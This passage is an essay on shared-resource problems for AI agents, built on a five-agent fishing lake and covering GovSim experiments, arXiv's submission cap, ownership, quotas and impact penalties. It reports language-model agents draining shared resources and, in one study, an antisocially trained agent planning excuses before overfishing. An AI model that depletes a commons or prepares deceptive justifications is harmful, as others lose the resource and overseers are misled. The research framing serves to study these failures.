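When all five agents fish, the stock runs out in month two, after each has caught 25 tonnes. At 10 tonnes a month, each would have caught 120 tonnes in a year. If one agent abstains throughout, the stock runs out in month three.

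They have wronged no owner, since the lake has none. An impact measure may not penalize them much either. If one agent had done nothing while the other four fished, the lake would still have been empty by the end of month three, so that agent's lasting effect is zero. The same is true of each of the others, though together they destroyed the entire stock. A measure that covered only one month would register a difference, because the lake starts month two with 50 tonnes if all five fish and 80 if one does not. Measuring over a longer period therefore hides the loss at the lake, although in Ana's garden it is necessary to count the dead fish.

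This happens because the lake can support three agents at this rate but not four. Three would take 45 tonnes, and the remaining 55 would refill the lake. At least two of the five would have to stop, so no agent can save the lake by stopping alone. A baseline in which nobody fishes would reveal the damage, but it would also penalize each agent for what the others did, giving each a reason to interfere with the others.

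Fisheries economists reached similar conclusions with more realistic models in the 1950s. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of language-model agents that overuse a shared resource, summarizes two of their results. In Schaefer's model, the sustainable catch is largest when the stock is half of what the water can support. Gordon showed that under open access, competition uses up the whole surplus that coordinated fishing would preserve.

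### Language models go fishing

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had language models fish this same lake. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents privately choose a catch each month, learn what the others took, and then discuss it. The resource collapses if the stock falls below 5 tonnes, and a run succeeds if it lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep grazing a pasture and factories polluting a river.

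Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never succeeded, and several used up the whole resource in the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3% of runs, but in 33.3% when a newcomer joined with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. Agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by 22%. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, people also overharvested when they were isolated and anonymous, but did better once they could talk.

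The models seem to have overused the resource more because they failed to predict the consequences than because they disregarded the other agents' interests. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They call this method universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" With the added sentence, the resource lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence also told the agents the sustainable amount, which they otherwise had to work out, so part of the improvement may come from not having to calculate it.

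GPT-4o is now an old model, and GovSim has had several successors. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) kept the original design, in which all five agents run on the same model. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) turned GovSim into a test of self-government. In one of its games, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents lasted an average of 10.8 rounds, compared with 10.2 for GPT-5.4 Mini and only 2.8 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. The games differ too much from the original to compare the results directly, but they show that a newer model can still fail quickly.

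Groups of identical agents may also make cooperation look easier than it is. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models to have prosocial or antisocial tendencies and found that prosocial groups sustained a fishery much longer. When one differently trained agent joined four that could sustain the fishery on their own, none of the mixed groups lasted 12 months. In one run, an agent with antisocial training planned its excuses before taking its catch.

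A small excess by one agent can empty the lake. If four agents each take 10 tonnes a month and the fifth takes 15, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tonnes to 90, 70 and then 30, and the fish run out in month four. The other four could prevent this by cutting their catches to 8.75 tonnes each, but the greedy agent would then benefit from their restraint.

### arXiv's two-paper limit

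A shortage of this kind has already occurred at arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before journal review. Volunteers check the submissions, and their time is scarce. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast people could produce papers, and moderators restrained the few who went far beyond it. Locke relied on this limit, and AI tools have weakened it. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

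On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the limits a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Authors had mostly needed no special permission to submit each additional paper. arXiv allows them to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards. Some of the strain on moderators came from people who ignored those conditions. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv as saying that many recent submissions do not meet them, and the chair of its editorial advisory council as blaming a relatively small proportion of authors for taking up much of the moderators' time. But good papers need moderators' attention too, so the queue still grows if enough people each submit one.

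Submissions rose again in the month the limit took effect. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the limit, and the total might have been higher without it. Still, a limit on each person does not cap the total. About 20,200 people submitting two papers each could have produced September's record. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

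Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv based the limit on its moderators' time rather than on how much science people are doing, and that even rejected papers count toward it. The complaint is fair, but any limit would have required choosing between protecting the moderators and publishing quickly.

Strictly speaking, arXiv has an owner, since an organization runs the server and can decide who uses it. The organization had allowed submissions on the assumption that people write slowly, and it could change the terms when that stopped being true, which nobody can do for a lake that is open to everyone. It had already started requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and had announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. These measures resemble some of Ostrom's rules about membership and penalties, although a one-year ban isn't a mild first penalty.

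### Giving the lake an owner

The most direct way to make the ownership test work here is to create an owner. Hardin's later article describes satellite photographs from 1974 that showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa. The patch was a fenced private ranch with plenty of grass, surrounded by land that nomads' herds had stripped bare. The ranch was divided into five sections, and the ranchers moved their animals to a new one each year so that the other four could recover. An owner of the lake would likewise have a reason to leave fish for next month, and the five agents would have someone to ask for permission.

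However, an owner protects the lake only as far as it suits them. The mathematician Colin Clark pointed out in 1973 that the sole owner of a slow-growing species may make more money by wiping it out. If a stock of whales worth $100 million grows by 2% a year, a sustainable catch earns $2 million a year. Selling every whale and investing the money at 5% earns $5 million a year. A robot that helped kill the whales would have the owner's consent.

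Private property also does little to prevent pollution, and Hardin thought it made it worse. A factory owner whose land reaches the middle of a stream may feel entitled to muddy the water. Similarly, Ana has every right to clear her garden, but the soil ends up in the pond. Air is even harder to protect through ownership, since nobody can fence it.

Consent also cannot determine who should first own the lake, because no one yet has the authority to give it away. A legislature or court has to decide whether it should go to the first person who fished there, the highest bidder or the town.

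Community ownership makes that choice less stark by giving the lake to the people who already use it. They could decide by majority vote, which Hardin called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". An outsider's agent would then need the group's permission, so the ownership test works again for outsiders. But a fisher in the group who loses the vote may have agreed to the procedure without agreeing to the smaller catch. Hardin also believed that shame stops working once a community has more than about 150 members. He based this on the experience of the Hutterites, a religious group that shares its property. The people who deploy agents may be far more numerous than that and may never meet.

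### Too many owners

If every owner could veto every use, nobody might be able to fish at all. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller, 1998) calls this an anticommons. Many people can exclude one another from the resource and nobody has an effective privilege of use, so it goes to waste. Hardin's pasture is the opposite case, because many people have the privilege of use and none has the right to exclude. Heller's main example was Moscow in the 1990s, where many shops stood empty while kiosks on the street outside were full of goods. He blamed governments for dividing the rights to the shops among too many people.

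As with the dust from Ana's digging, unanimous consent is very hard to get. If the lake had 50 owners, each 90% likely to agree to a sensible fishing plan, the chance that all would agree is about 0.5%, even if agents could collect the answers in a minute.

Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, disputes Heller's account of Moscow. Sawers argues that kiosks cost less to set up, which mattered when credit was scarce, and that taxes, corruption and organized crime discouraged larger businesses. If Sawers is right, Heller's example is weak evidence that overlapping rights leave things unused. But whatever happened in Moscow, unanimous consent is harder to get as more people must agree, which is a good reason to let a group decide by some rule short of unanimity.

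### A trustee for the public

Under the public trust doctrine in American law, states hold certain waters, and the land beneath them, as trustees for the public. Illinois once granted a railroad a large part of the bed of Lake Michigan along the Chicago waterfront and later revoked the grant. In *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), the US Supreme Court upheld the revocation because a state could not give up control of the harbor as if it were ordinary property.

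An agent can ask a trustee, but the trustee, like the guardian of Ben's daughter, has to decide in someone else's interest, in this case the public's. Los Angeles, for example, lowered the level of Mono Lake by diverting streams that fed it. In 1983, the Supreme Court of California held that the state had to consider the public trust when it allocated water and protect the lake where feasible. The court didn't ban the diversions or say how much water the lake needed. State regulators set that amount in 1994, after weighing the city's need for water against the lake's wildlife and scenery.

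The agent can therefore follow the trustee's permit instead of judging for itself what is worth protecting. Somebody still has to make that judgment, and the permit is only as good as the judgment behind it. The doctrine traditionally covers only tidal and navigable waters, so it may not apply to a small pond behind Ana's garden.

### Quotas

Someone must have the power to enforce a quota, but nobody has to own the fish. The crudest kind of quota limits only the total catch. According to Hardin's article, this makes fishers compete to catch fish quickly and overspend on boats. Software would make the race worse. If the five agents shared a limit of 50 tonnes a month, the fastest might claim all of it in the first second.

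Dividing the total into shares of 10 tonnes would end the race, as stinting did on English pastures. But if a sixth agent arrives and also gets 10 tonnes, the total catch rises to 60 and the stock runs out in month three. arXiv has the same problem, and it is especially serious with AI agents because a principal can cheaply make more of them. The shares should therefore belong to principals and add up to a fixed total, so six principals would get about 8.3 tonnes each.

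Once shares exist, the permission test works well, because an agent that takes 11 tonnes has plainly exceeded what its principal may authorize. The contested decision is now made by whoever sets the total catch. A total of 50 tonnes gives the largest steady catch, but it halves the stock every month before the stock recovers. People who come to watch herons might prefer a limit of 20 tonnes. Biologists can tell them what each limit would do to the lake, but not which result they should want.

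### An impact limit for unowned things

Most of what agents affect has no trustee or quota, and Ana's robot may start digging tomorrow, before either could be set up. The combined rule from the garden example already applies an impact penalty to unowned things. The lake example shows that this penalty needs to change when many agents use the same thing.

A designer could borrow universalization and calculate each agent's penalty as if every agent in its position did the same. If each of the five took 15 tonnes, the lake would be empty, so each would receive the penalty for the whole collapse. If each took 10, the lake would refill every month, leaving no lasting loss to penalize. This assumption is realistic when the agents are copies of one model, because whoever trains the model shapes the behavior of all the copies at once.

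To calculate the penalty, the agent needs to know roughly how many others are fishing, and it may not be able to find out. The others may also not use such a rule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that restrained agents can quickly lose out to counterparties that take as much as they can. It describes agents that share a daily pool of credits for software services, and notes that they may overlook the need to preserve a shared resource unless someone specifies it. It suggests monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions, which are close to Ostrom's remedies. An impact limit inside one agent can prevent damage that this agent would cause alone, but it preserves none of a shared resource when four other agents take as much as they can.

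Ana's robot is the only threat to the pond, so a limit on the robot's own impact could save the fish. Suppose a barrier that keeps the soil out costs $40. The robot should propose the barrier to Ana if the penalty for killing the fish is equivalent to $1,000, but not if it is equivalent to $10. The designer could leave such a question about the flowerpot to Ben, because he owns it. Nobody owns the fish, so the designer has to choose the penalty, or a legislature could set it, as legislatures do when they tax pollution. That would at least give the people who live around the pond a vote on it.
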